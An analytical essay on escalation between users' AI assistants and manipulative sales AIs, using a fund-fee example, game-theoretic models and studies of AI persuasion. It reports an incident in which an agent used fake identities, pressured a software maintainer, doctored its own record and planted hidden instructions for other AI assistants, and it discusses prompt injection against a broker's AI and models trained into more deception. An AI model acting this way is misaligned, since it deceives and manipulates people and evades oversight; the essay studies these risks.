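# Escalation between user-side AI assistants and manipulative AI systems

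## What user-side assistants, manipulation and counter-manipulation are

A user-side assistant is an AI system that acts for one user and is meant to serve that user's interests. It may compare products, negotiate, or follow a conversation between the user and a company's chatbot. The systems it encounters work for someone else, and some will try to manipulate the user. The assistant can respond by telling the user what is happening or by using manipulation itself. Using manipulation could lead to escalation, in which more manipulation by one side leads the other to use more.

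Suppose a user with £10,000 to invest is talking to a broker's AI about two funds, and her own assistant can see the whole conversation. The set-up is adapted from an experiment on warning people of manipulation. Both funds hold much the same shares, but one charges 0.2% a year and the other 1.5%. The broker earns more from the more expensive fund, and its AI has instructions to move clients towards that fund without letting them know. The AI tells the user that the offer closes tonight and that most people her age have already switched. When she asks about costs, it talks about past returns. If the shares grow by 6% a year before fees, the more expensive fund leaves her about £6,800 worse off after twenty years.

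In this case, the manipulator is the broker's AI together with the broker who runs it. They try to manipulate the user towards a goal she has not endorsed.

### Manipulation and rational persuasion

A broker's AI could also sell the more expensive fund honestly, by laying out its record and fee and arguing that the manager is worth the money. The current form, for AI, of the distinction between this and what happens in the fund case comes from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines persuasion as influence that a person can at least in theory resist, unlike coercion, and divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Both are likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do. Rational persuasion works by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy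 evidence, while manipulation works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decisions. Deception, which plants a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. The false deadline in the fund case is deceptive. The remark about people her age may be true and still be manipulative, because it works through pressure to conform.

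Under this definition, output can be manipulative whatever its motive and whoever benefits. An assistant that exploits a bias to get its user into the cheap fund therefore produces manipulative output, just as the broker's AI does. Output can also be manipulative when the user is aware of the pressure. El-Sayed and colleagues adopt a distinction from bioethics between influence that bypasses reason, below the level of awareness, and influence that counters reason by stirring an emotion, such as fear, that the person can consciously feel.

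The two kinds of persuasion mix in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session, and they concede that the theoretical distinction is hard to maintain. Any rule that forbids an assistant to manipulate is hard to apply for the same reason.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, used the distinction in experiments at Google DeepMind. In nine studies, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India completed tasks on public policy, finance or health. Each participant stated a view, then either read cards slanted towards one side or chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns. They then stated their view again and made small decisions that seemed to have real consequences. In some chats the model had instructions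 to use particular manipulative tactics. In others it had only a covert goal and an instruction not to invent misinformation or deceive. The finance task is much like the fund case. Participants divided a hypothetical sum between two funds while the model argued for one of them, but the funds differed in risk rather than fees.

The researchers checked only the policy chats for manipulative cues, using another language model as the judge. They counted eight kinds of cue, including appeals to fear, false urgency and pressure to conform. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the covert goal. If this carries over to sales, a broker that only gives its AI a target will get some manipulation without asking for it.

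However, more manipulation did not reliably lead to more influence. The model had its strongest effects in finance and its weakest in health. In finance, instructing the model to manipulate raised the share of people whose existing view hardened, but made no significant difference to how many switched sides or staked a bonus on their portfolio. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while maligning other people and sowing doubt about the person's surroundings were associated with more. These are correlations, and the model may well appeal to fear when someone is already resisting it. The measure of success also counts every change of mind in the model's favour, including those produced by legitimate arguments. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that frightening people makes them more compliant, which matters for an assistant that might frighten its user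 for her own good.

### Epistemic autonomy

On these accounts, manipulation damages the person's own reasoning. Epistemic autonomy is a person's ability to form and revise beliefs through their own reasoning, on grounds they can recognise and would endorse. It does not require anyone to work everything out alone. A user is still reasoning when she accepts her assistant's figure for the fee because the assistant has been right before and she could look the figure up.

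A user-side assistant can manipulate its user even when it leads her to the right choice. Suppose she chooses the low-fee fund because her assistant made up a story about clients of this broker who lost their savings. She has the same money as if she had chosen it by comparing fees, but she has learned nothing that would help her judge the next fund, and she would probably disown her belief if she found out where it came from. This suggests a rough test for manipulation, which is whether a person still stands by a belief after learning everything about how it arose.

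Akbulut and colleagues make a corresponding distinction between process harm and outcome harm. Manipulation always causes process harm because it works against the person's deliberation, but it causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the result is bad for the person. Some laws regulate manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The invented story might be allowed under that standard, since it leaves the user richer.

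There is a reasonable case for allowing counter-manipulation here. El-Sayed and colleagues follow a common view in philosophy and call manipulation a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it is wrong in itself but can be outweighed by other considerations. A defender of counter-manipulation can say that £6,800 is a lot of money, that the broker's AI manipulated first, and that one small scare from a friendly system does the user little harm. The weakness of this defence is that it assumes there will be only one scare. If the scare works, the broker has a reason to change its AI before the next client arrives, and the assistant may then need a bigger scare. Judging whether this would happen requires looking at incentives and evidence, not only definitions.

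### What counter-manipulation can aim at

Counter-manipulation is manipulation by a user-side assistant in response to manipulation by another system. The alternative is open defence, in which the assistant discloses its methods and aims to the user and makes only truthful claims. The target of the manipulation matters, because an argument against manipulating the user may not apply to tricking a chatbot.

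The most direct form of counter-manipulation targets the user. In the fund case, the assistant might hint that the broker is under criminal investigation, or bring up the user's worst financial memory just as she is about to sign. This would frighten her away from the broker, and she would mistake the fear for her own judgement. An assistant that defends her openly would point out that the fund's documents mention no deadline, show the two fees side by side, and explain that it is raising this because the replies look like an attempt to rush her. She could check all of this and still buy the more expensive fund.

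The assistant can target the broker's AI instead of the user. It might try to change that system's behavior by giving it false information, for instance that the user already holds an offer from a cheaper rival, or by hiding text in a document that instructs the system to recommend the 0.2% fund. Calling this manipulation stretches the word somewhat, because the definitions above concern people's decisions and the broker's AI may have no autonomy to lose. Instead of using falsehoods or hidden commands, the assistant could ask the broker's AI outright for the total yearly cost, withhold personal details that would help it aim its pitch, or advise the user to end the conversation.

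An assistant might also manipulate the people behind the broker's AI, or third parties who have nothing to do with the sale. It might write to the broker's compliance officer in the name of an invented journalist, or post fake reviews to drive away the firm's other customers. This harms people who never agreed to have the assistant act on them and who may have done nothing wrong. The open alternative is to send a truthful complaint to the broker or the regulator, in the user's name and with her consent, with the transcript attached.

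A defence can use only true claims and still not be open. The assistant could accurately say that the more expensive fund had one terrible month and that the broker once paid a fine, and leave the user with the false impression that her money is about to vanish. Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering, and the requirement to disclose methods and aims is partly meant to rule it out.

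### How capable the other side already is

Manipulation by AI systems matters because they can be good at changing minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including experts, in four experiments with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a human or an AI persuader. AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, 5.6 points further than the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours on average and stood to win up to £1,000. In a separate test, AI was more than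 three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

The advantage seems to come from volume and speed. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and pace, it lost its lead over debaters who had since had extra coaching. The AI was instructed to persuade by providing information, so the results are evidence of persuasive power but not of manipulation. They do suggest that the user in the fund case cannot check claims as fast as the broker's AI produces them. An assistant can at least read that fast, which is a good reason to have one but doesn't settle how it should behave.

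There is much less evidence that an AI system will manipulate a stranger unprompted, outside a staged conversation, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed some in August 2026. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a routine test of hacking ability. In 10 of them, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Agents also tried to plant hidden instructions where other people's AI coding assistants might pick them up.

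Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. According to AISI, deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing a hard task. But the conditions were unusual. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means. It is also unclear how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. The incident shows that such behaviour can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary use, and a cyber test differs considerably from a broker's sales chat.

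AI developers have begun to treat the risk as worth monitoring. Google DeepMind has added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework for tracking dangerous capabilities (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*).

### Where the worry about escalation came from

Concern about AI manipulation predates the systems that now make it pressing. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), an essay posted on the forum LessWrong and on the website of the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, listed six kinds of tool that might make people easier to steer. They range from software that analyses audiences, through persuasive chatbots and "coaches" that tell a human what to say next, to inputs that make another AI change sides. The essay compared these tools and the defences against them to weapons and armour, where the advantage has shifted back and forth over the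 centuries. Kokotajlo thought the advantage might now shift towards the persuasion tools, partly because an AI system can learn from millions of conversations, while people are slow to learn to see through propaganda.

The rival parties in Kokotajlo's essay are ideologies. He expected some of them to use persuasion tools to win over outsiders and to fortify their own followers against the other side. Fortifying followers in this way is counter-manipulation applied to the user's own mind. Kokotajlo also considered the hopeful idea that truth would tend to win if every side had equally good software for making arguments. He judged this possible but not probable, and added that setting the rules of debate might make it true in some domains. He labelled the whole essay speculation, and expected public reasoning to worsen gradually while defences also improved. He proposed that somebody investigate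 the matter more thoroughly than he had, if only so that others could prepare, because he doubted that much could be done to prevent the decline.

*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) proposed more specific remedies. Society could avoid building very persuasive systems or limit the time people spend with them. It could also learn to tell manipulative systems from informative ones, and ban the manipulative ones or attach disclaimers to them. Individuals could run AI filters over what they read, or get other help, such as training in critical thinking and ways to verify that they are talking to a human. Such a filter is a user-side assistant with an openly defensive purpose. The essay recommends that AI laboratories train models for truthfulness and calibration, prohibit manipulative uses of their products, and avoid tuning models on naive customer feedback, which tends to reward telling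 people what they want to hear. This advice applies to the assistant as much as to the broker's AI, since an assistant that learned from its user's approval could start to flatter her.

Barnes also described how defending against manipulation could go wrong. People who fear manipulation by somebody else's AI have a reason to limit themselves and their children to material that fits their own ideology, and in the extreme case society splits into isolated groups that can no longer reason together. She estimated that persuasion poses perhaps a tenth of the risk of the more standard scenarios in which AI systems pursue their own goals, and she called her probabilities for the technology "very made-up numbers". Both essays assume that competition will drive advances in persuasion. The fund case depends on how the broker would change its AI once it learned that users' assistants had started to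 manipulate back, which neither essay models.

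## When counter-manipulation makes the other side manipulate more

Suppose the broker in the fund case learns that clients' assistants have started frightening them away from the expensive fund. The broker could leave its AI alone, make it more manipulative, or stop trying to sell to clients who have such an assistant. Game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has several models that fit parts of this situation. Their predictions differ, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how effort turns into influence.

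### A game with two choices

In the simplest model, each side either restrains itself or manipulates, and both choose at the same time. The table gives the payoffs, with the assistant's first.

| | Broker's AI restrains itself | Broker's AI manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Assistant manipulates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the broker's AI restrains itself, the assistant gets 5 by manipulating and 3 by holding back. If the broker's AI manipulates, the assistant gets 1 by manipulating and 0 by holding back. Manipulating is better for the assistant either way, and the same holds for the broker's AI. Both therefore manipulate and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This outcome is an equilibrium because neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. The game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Smith (2020), in *The Influence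 of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, names as one of the two most influential ways of modelling an arms race. If the same two sides meet repeatedly, the threat of later punishment can sustain restraint.

The game fits the fund case badly. It models how mutual restraint breaks down, but the broker's AI is already manipulating when the assistant has to decide. The assistant is therefore choosing only between the payoffs in the right-hand column, 0 and 1.

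The payoffs also leave out any harm that the assistant does to its own user. Suppose a faithful assistant counts that harm as a loss of 2.5. Manipulating now gets it 2.5 against a restrained rival and −1.5 against a manipulative one, so it does better to restrain itself in both cases. The broker still does best by manipulating, and it gets 5. This removes the dilemma and gives the broker its favourite outcome, at least as long as the assistant has no defence other than manipulation. The game also cannot represent escalation, because each side can only manipulate or restrain itself, not manipulate more or less.

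### A contest in which effort can vary

Economists use contest models for rivals who each spend effort to improve their chance of winning a prize. The best-known formula comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. He applied it in 1980 to rent-seeking, in which firms or groups spend money to win favours from the state, as Skaperdas, Toukan and Vaidya (2016), in *Difference-Form Persuasion Contests*, recount. Let *a* be the amount of manipulation the assistant uses and *m* the amount the manipulator uses. The assistant's chance of success is then

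*a* / (*a* + *m*).

The assistant wins half the time if both sides put in equal effort, and a quarter of the time if the manipulator puts in three times as much.

Let *V* be the value of winning and *c* the cost to the manipulator of each unit of effort. On average the manipulator earns *Vm*/(*a* + *m*) − *cm*. One more small unit of effort raises its expected winnings by *Va*/(*a* + *m*)² and costs *c*, so it should keep adding effort until these two amounts are equal. Solving for *m* gives its best reply to any given effort by the assistant:

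*m* = √(*Va*/*c*) − *a*.

With *V* = 100 and *c* = 1, the best replies are as follows.

| Assistant's effort | Manipulator's best reply | Total pressure on the user | Assistant's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 10% |
| 9 | 21 | 30 | 30% |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| 49 | 21 | 70 | 70% |
| 81 | 9 | 90 | 90% |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

As the assistant manipulates more, so does the manipulator, until the assistant's effort reaches 25 and the two sides are level. Beyond that point the manipulator cuts back, and at 100 it gives up. The same formula therefore produces escalation below 25 and deterrence above it. This happens because additional effort is worth more when the result is in doubt, and strengthening the assistant makes the result more uncertain until the sides are level, then more certain after that.

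The total pressure on the user rises all the way down the table, even in the lower half, where the broker's AI manipulates less. By the time the broker's AI stops manipulating her, her own assistant is applying 100 units of manipulation, ten times what she faced from both systems together in the top row. This kind of deterrence protects her money but not her reasoning, unless the same amount of manipulation does less damage when it comes from a friendly system.

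The assistant also has a best reply, and an equilibrium is a pair of efforts that are best replies to each other. If the assistant, like the manipulative system, values winning at 100 and loses 1 for each unit of effort, the only equilibrium is for each side to put in 25 units. Each side then wins half the time and gains 25 on average after subtracting its effort. If they decided the winner by coin toss instead, each would gain 50 on average.

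### An assistant that counts harm to its user

If the assistant also counts the harm it does to the user, each unit of its manipulation lowers its payoff by 2, with 1 for effort and 1 for harm. Each unit of the manipulator's own manipulation still lowers the manipulator's payoff by 1. In equilibrium, the assistant uses 11.1 units of manipulation and the manipulator uses 22.2. Total pressure on the user falls from 50 to 33.3, and the assistant's chance of success falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

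If the assistant gives the harm more weight, so that its unit cost is 4, the efforts are 4 and 16. Total pressure is then 20 and the chance of success is 1/5. In this model, total pressure and the chance of success always fall together, so the user of a more scrupulous assistant faces less manipulation but has a lower chance of success. In the fund case, lowering that chance from 1/2 to 1/3 raises her expected loss over twenty years from £3,400 to about £4,500.

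These figures assume that both sides choose at once. An assistant's developer might instead fix its policy first and let brokers adapt to it. *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Dixit, 1987) shows that a favourite who can commit in advance chooses more effort than if both sides chose at once, and an underdog chooses less. The assistant with a unit cost of 2 is the underdog here. If it commits first and takes the manipulator's reply into account, its best effort is 6.25 instead of 11.1. The manipulator then chooses 18.75, and the total pressure drops to 25.

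So far the assistant has counted only the harm from its own manipulation. A faithful assistant should presumably also count the manipulation it provokes. Suppose it moves first and counts every unit of pressure on the user as a harm of 1, whichever system applies it. Its best choice is then not to counter-manipulate at all, because any effort that raises its expected winnings raises the total pressure on the user by the same amount. The gain and the harm cancel, leaving the assistant worse off by the effort it made. An assistant that gave the harm less weight would still manipulate somewhat, so the result depends on how much the user's undisturbed judgement is worth compared with the prize, which the model cannot determine.

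### Open defence in the same contest

Open defence can also provoke the manipulator. Suppose the assistant puts 25 units of effort into open defence. If this sways the user as much as 25 units of manipulation would, the manipulator's best reply is again 25 units of manipulation. For example, the broker might have its AI claim that the assistant takes money from a rival firm.

The user, though, now faces 25 units of manipulation instead of 50, because the assistant's share consists of true claims that she can inspect. These claims also cause no harm that would make the assistant hold back, so its odds stay even.

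Open defence may be less persuasive than manipulation. Suppose a unit of it sways the user only half as much. In equilibrium, each side then puts in 22.2 units of effort, and the assistant wins a third of the time. Its odds were the same with counter-manipulation when it counted the harm to its user, but here the user faces 22.2 units of manipulation instead of 33.3. On these numbers, counter-manipulation improves the user's odds only if it is more than twice as persuasive as open defence for the same effort, which experiments would have to test.

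Truth may also make defending easier. Skaperdas and his co-authors studied contests in which the side with the truth finds evidence more easily, and found that the effort each side chooses can add to this initial advantage. For example, a true statement about a fund's fees is easy to support with the fund's own documents, which wouldn't support a false deadline.

### How much depends on the formula

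Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, use the example of a trial to justify applying Tullock's formula when the prize is somebody's opinion. Both parties spend resources on evidence. The court starts with a prior belief about the defendant's guilt, compares the strength of the two sides' evidence, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. The parties do not know exactly what the court believed beforehand, so they cannot be sure of the verdict. Under suitable assumptions, each side's chance of winning follows a formula of Tullock's type. If the parties did know the court's prior belief, the side that spent more resources would win for certain.

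This derivation assumes an audience that doesn't ask who produced the evidence or why. Skaperdas and Vaidya think this is a reasonable approximation for advertising and political campaigns as well as for juries. It poorly describes a user whose assistant tells her that the messages come from a system that stands to earn a commission. Such a warning changes how much weight she gives the broker's messages, and the formula cannot represent that change as a larger *a*.

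The same paper derives a rival formula, in which evidence turns up by chance. Each side's effort raises its probability *q* of finding something persuasive, and the assistant's chance of success is

1/2 + (*s*/2) × [*q*(*a*) − *q*(*m*)],

where *s* measures how strongly the evidence moves the audience. The manipulator's gain from additional effort now depends only on its own effort. Skaperdas and colleagues show that its best reply is therefore flat. It manipulates just as much against an assistant that manipulates as against one that does not, and there is neither escalation nor deterrence.

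When one side's evidence is more potent than the other's, each side's best level of spending again depends on its rival's, but in the opposite direction to Tullock's model. The stronger side spends less as its rival spends more, and the weaker side spends more. This happens because two opposing pieces of evidence cancel each other out in the model. The stronger side's evidence is most valuable when the rival has none, so it gains less from searching when the rival is more active. The weaker side's evidence is most valuable when it cancels something powerful, so it gains more from searching when the rival is more active. A broker's AI with the upper hand would therefore respond to a more active rival by spending more under Tullock's formula and less under this one.

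Results also change with the returns to effort. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) analyses a general version in which a power, which may differ between contestants, determines how effort turns into influence. If the power is above 1, so that effort brings increasing returns over some range, a contestant takes part only when it expects at least to break even. With a power of 2 for both sides and the prize still at 100, the manipulator's best reply rises to 50 as the assistant's effort rises to 50, then drops to zero if the assistant goes higher. An observer would therefore see only escalation before the manipulator quit.

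The model also assumes that the user herself offers no resistance. In Tullock's formula, a manipulator that faces no assistant wins with the slightest effort. Real users have some scepticism, which one can represent by adding a fixed amount to the assistant's effort. If her scepticism is worth 25 units, the manipulator puts in 25 units of effort before the assistant does anything, and any effort the assistant adds makes the manipulator reduce its own. Escalation therefore matters most for credulous users, who also most need an assistant.

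### Repeated rounds of retraining

A contest of this kind ends after one round of choices. Brokers and developers of assistants would probably adjust their systems repeatedly, each responding to the other's latest version. The standard model of such a process comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began to put the causes of war into equations while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. He described how two countries' levels of arms, *x* and *y*, change over time:

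d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *αx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *βy* + *h*

Here *x* can stand for the assistant's level of manipulation and *y* for the manipulator's. The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each side reacts to the other, while *α* and *β* measure how strongly expense and fatigue reduce each side's own level. The constants *g* and *h* represent motives that don't depend on what the rival does. For the broker, *h* would be the higher fee.

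The lecture text *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* shows that the two levels settle if *αβ* is greater than *kl*, which roughly means that restraint outweighs reaction. If *αβ* is smaller, the levels move away from any balance.

In the fund case, suppose each round of retraining is one unit of time, *α* and *β* are both 0.5, the broker has a motive of 8, and the assistant has no motive of its own. If the assistant never answers manipulation with manipulation, *k* is zero and the broker's AI settles at a manipulation level of 16. If both sides react with a strength of 0.3, the assistant settles at 15 and the broker's AI at 25. The process is stable, but the broker's AI manipulates over 50% more than it would if the assistant never responded in kind. If both react with a strength of 0.6, neither level settles, and both eventually grow by about 10% a round. In practice something would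 stop the growth, even if only the user walking away or no longer believing either system.

The stability condition implies that one side can prevent a runaway on its own. If *k* is zero, then *kl* is zero and the condition always holds. An assistant that uses only open defence has a *k* of zero by definition. The broker may still react to the assistant's warnings and fee comparisons. In the equations, this reaction acts like a larger *h*, which raises the level of manipulation but does not make it grow without limit.

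The outcome also depends on what each side reacts to. Richardson considered a variant in which each side tries only to close the gap between its rival's level and its own. In that variant, the levels always settle. Richardson rejected it as an adequate account of nations because arms races do happen.

Smith reports that Richardson said his equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". That was a limitation for a theory of statesmen, but it may matter less for sales software that a company retrains every week on whatever closed the most sales, because escalation can then occur without anyone deciding on it.

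The evidence for the model is weak, however. Richardson tested it on the years before the First World War. The combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. When he plotted the yearly increases against the totals, the points lay almost on a straight line with a slope that implied instability, but there were only four of them. Smith notes that budgets can grow like this without any reaction between rivals, for instance because each country's arms industry pushes for more or because both are responding to a third country. Later studies found only limited evidence of stable reactions between rivals' spending. India and Pakistan fitted the pattern better than most from 1962 to 1997, but it seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

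The same difficulty will arise with AI persuasion. If sales systems become more manipulative after assistants spread, the cause may be better models or competition between brokers rather than the assistants. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to compare brokers whose clients have counter-manipulating assistants with similar brokers whose clients do not.

### When defence looks like attack

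*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), is the classic account of how rivals can end up in an arms race that neither wants. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open. Any navy strong enough to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, so it threatened them whatever the British intended.

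The models above all start with a seller that wants to manipulate, so they leave out the possibility that counter-manipulation could create manipulators as well as provoke existing ones. For example, suppose a second broker's AI describes both funds fairly, but a client's assistant, expecting manipulation, hints to her that the firm is under criminal investigation. The broker loses the sale and cannot tell whether the assistant was protecting its user or working for a competitor. The broker may decide that honest selling is no longer profitable and start to pressure clients, even though both sides would have preferred an honest conversation.

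Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two things. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which he measured by whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar spent on attack. If it takes less, each side can answer the other's increase with a smaller one, so the increases shrink and the race settles. This corresponds to the stable case in Richardson's equations. It is hard to say whether attack or defence has the advantage in persuasion. An assistant can check the broker's claims as fast as they arrive, but the user still has to read and believe the assistant's answers.

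The other factor is whether one can tell defence from attack. Jervis observed that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and he cited a mid-nineteenth-century Philadelphia newspaper that called concealed knives and sword canes useless for defence. Manipulation of the user is similar, because it usually works only while she doesn't notice it. An assistant that relies on it can hardly prove to an honest seller that its purpose is defensive. Open defence is more like a fortress, visible to everyone and unable to advance. If the assistant shows the honest broker's client both fees and says why, the broker may dislike the comparison but has no reason to fear a hidden attack.

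The distinction is imperfect. Jervis points out that criminals can use bulletproof vests as well as policemen. Similarly, a manipulative broker's AI can imitate an open warning by telling the user that her assistant is biased.

Jervis combined the two factors to describe four possible worlds. The worst is the one in which attack has the advantage and looks the same as defence, because even peaceful states must then arm as aggressors do. If defence has the advantage but still looks like attack, the dilemma persists in a milder form. If attack has the advantage but is recognisable, peaceful states need not frighten each other, but aggressors can still win. He called the last world, in which defence is both stronger and recognisable, "doubly stable". Assistants that defend their users openly would help to make defence recognisable but not stronger, so a user with an open assistant could still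 lose to a skilled manipulator.

Jervis also considered how much a state loses if it cooperates and its rival does not. When that loss is small, the state can wait to see what its rival does instead of arming out of fear. In the fund case, a right to cancel the purchase within two weeks would keep the user's loss small. Her assistant could let the conversation run, check the claims afterwards and advise her to cancel if they were false, so it would not need to frighten her before she signs. If the purchase were irreversible, the temptation to act early and on thin evidence would be greater.

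The security dilemma explains escalation only between parties that would both accept a peaceful outcome. The first broker would not, because it earns more if the user makes a mistake, so an assistant cannot stop the manipulation by looking harmless. Jervis also warned against mistaking an aggressor for a nervous neighbour. British leaders in the 1930s understood the danger of provoking a nervous neighbour, but they treated Hitler as one and pursued a policy that helped bring on disaster. An assistant that never counter-manipulates still has to recognise a determined manipulator and defend its user firmly by other means.

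### Models with AI persuaders

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) applies a model of this kind to AI systems. Several AI advisers, each built by a designer with its own aims, talk to one user. If the user's interests can be written as a weighted average of the designers' interests, and an adviser fully loyal to her could have led her to the best decision, then she does as well in every equilibrium as she would have done with the loyal adviser. Competition among biased advisers can therefore protect her even if none of them is on her side. In the fund case, this might work if one broker profits from expensive funds and another from cheap ones. It would give her no assurance if every broker she could consult earned more from high fees and had no stake in low ones.

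The user in this game draws the correct conclusion from everything she hears, so advisers cannot manipulate her by exploiting weaknesses in her reasoning. The result does not show what happens when they can.

*Verification Required* (2026) has language models play both senders, who try to persuade, and receivers, who decide what to believe. It treats the choice of model as each side's strategy. In the smaller of its two test environments, one pairing was an equilibrium, with a Kimi K2 model as the best sender against a particular Gemini 3 model, which was in turn the best receiver against it. The larger environment had no stable pairing, so one side always had a reason to switch to another model. Such switching could continue indefinitely without manipulation increasing, so constant change in the two sides' systems is not by itself a sign of escalation. The receiver in these games has no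 assistant that could warn it or manipulate it in reply to the sender.

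## Evidence of escalation from AI experiments and from rival influence campaigns

The models in the previous section give different predictions of how a broker would respond to an assistant that manipulates back. Experiments and past influence campaigns can help, but they bear on three separate claims. The competition claim is that sellers who compete for the same users manipulate them more, even if nobody manipulates on the users' behalf. The resistance claim is that a system pushes harder when the person it is talking to doubts it. The counter-manipulation claim is that a manipulator increases its efforts when somebody manipulates in reply, and only this claim describes escalation.

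If competition drives brokers to manipulate, they will do so however a user-side assistant behaves. If users' resistance provokes them, an honest warning can provoke them too, because it makes the user resist. An assistant's refusal to manipulate prevents escalation only if counter-manipulation is what provokes brokers to escalate.

### Training models to win over a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether language models become less honest when trained to win over an audience. ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists the paper for 2026. The title comes from an essay in which the god Moloch stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

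The experiment used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and social media posts from news articles. Both had instructions to stay faithful to the source. The audience was a third model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters with short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two competing messages, wrote thoughts about them and chose one.

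El and Zou trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, a model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or article, then learned to imitate the one that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that produced it. In text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each character in the audience had written about the two messages. These comments can show which parts of a message worked, not just which message won.

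After training, each model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for misconduct. In the headline results, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The table gives the results behind these figures. A model that had learned nothing useful would win 50% of the time.

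| Task and type of misconduct | Model | Training | Contests won | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| | Qwen | Text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| | Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
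| | Qwen | Text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| | Llama | Text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| | Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| | Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

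Two of the headline pairs of figures combine results from different training runs. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation comes from Llama after text feedback. In elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the rise in disinformation from Qwen. Only the social media figures come from one model trained with one method.

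Some of the increases are also very small in absolute terms. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and in two of those checks it flagged 2.54% of them both before and after training, so the whole difference comes from the remaining check. Oddly, training made Qwen's pitches more deceptive but hardly improved its sales. On social media, Qwen's disinformation almost tripled, while Llama's fell.

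The measure of disinformation is crude because GPT-4o flagged only numbers that did not appear in the source. It would therefore count a true figure from another source as disinformation and miss a false claim that contained no number. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model's post put the toll at 80. The measure of misrepresentation in sales is closer to what a regulator would care about. In the paper's example, a pitch praised the soft silicone of a watch case whose description did not specify the material.

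El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The trained models won at least about as often as before, and misrepresentation in sales rose by 18.0% on average. Populist language in campaign statements rose by 19.3%, compared with about 10% with the first audience. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The harm therefore depends partly on the audience, and a simulated audience may reward different things from a real one.

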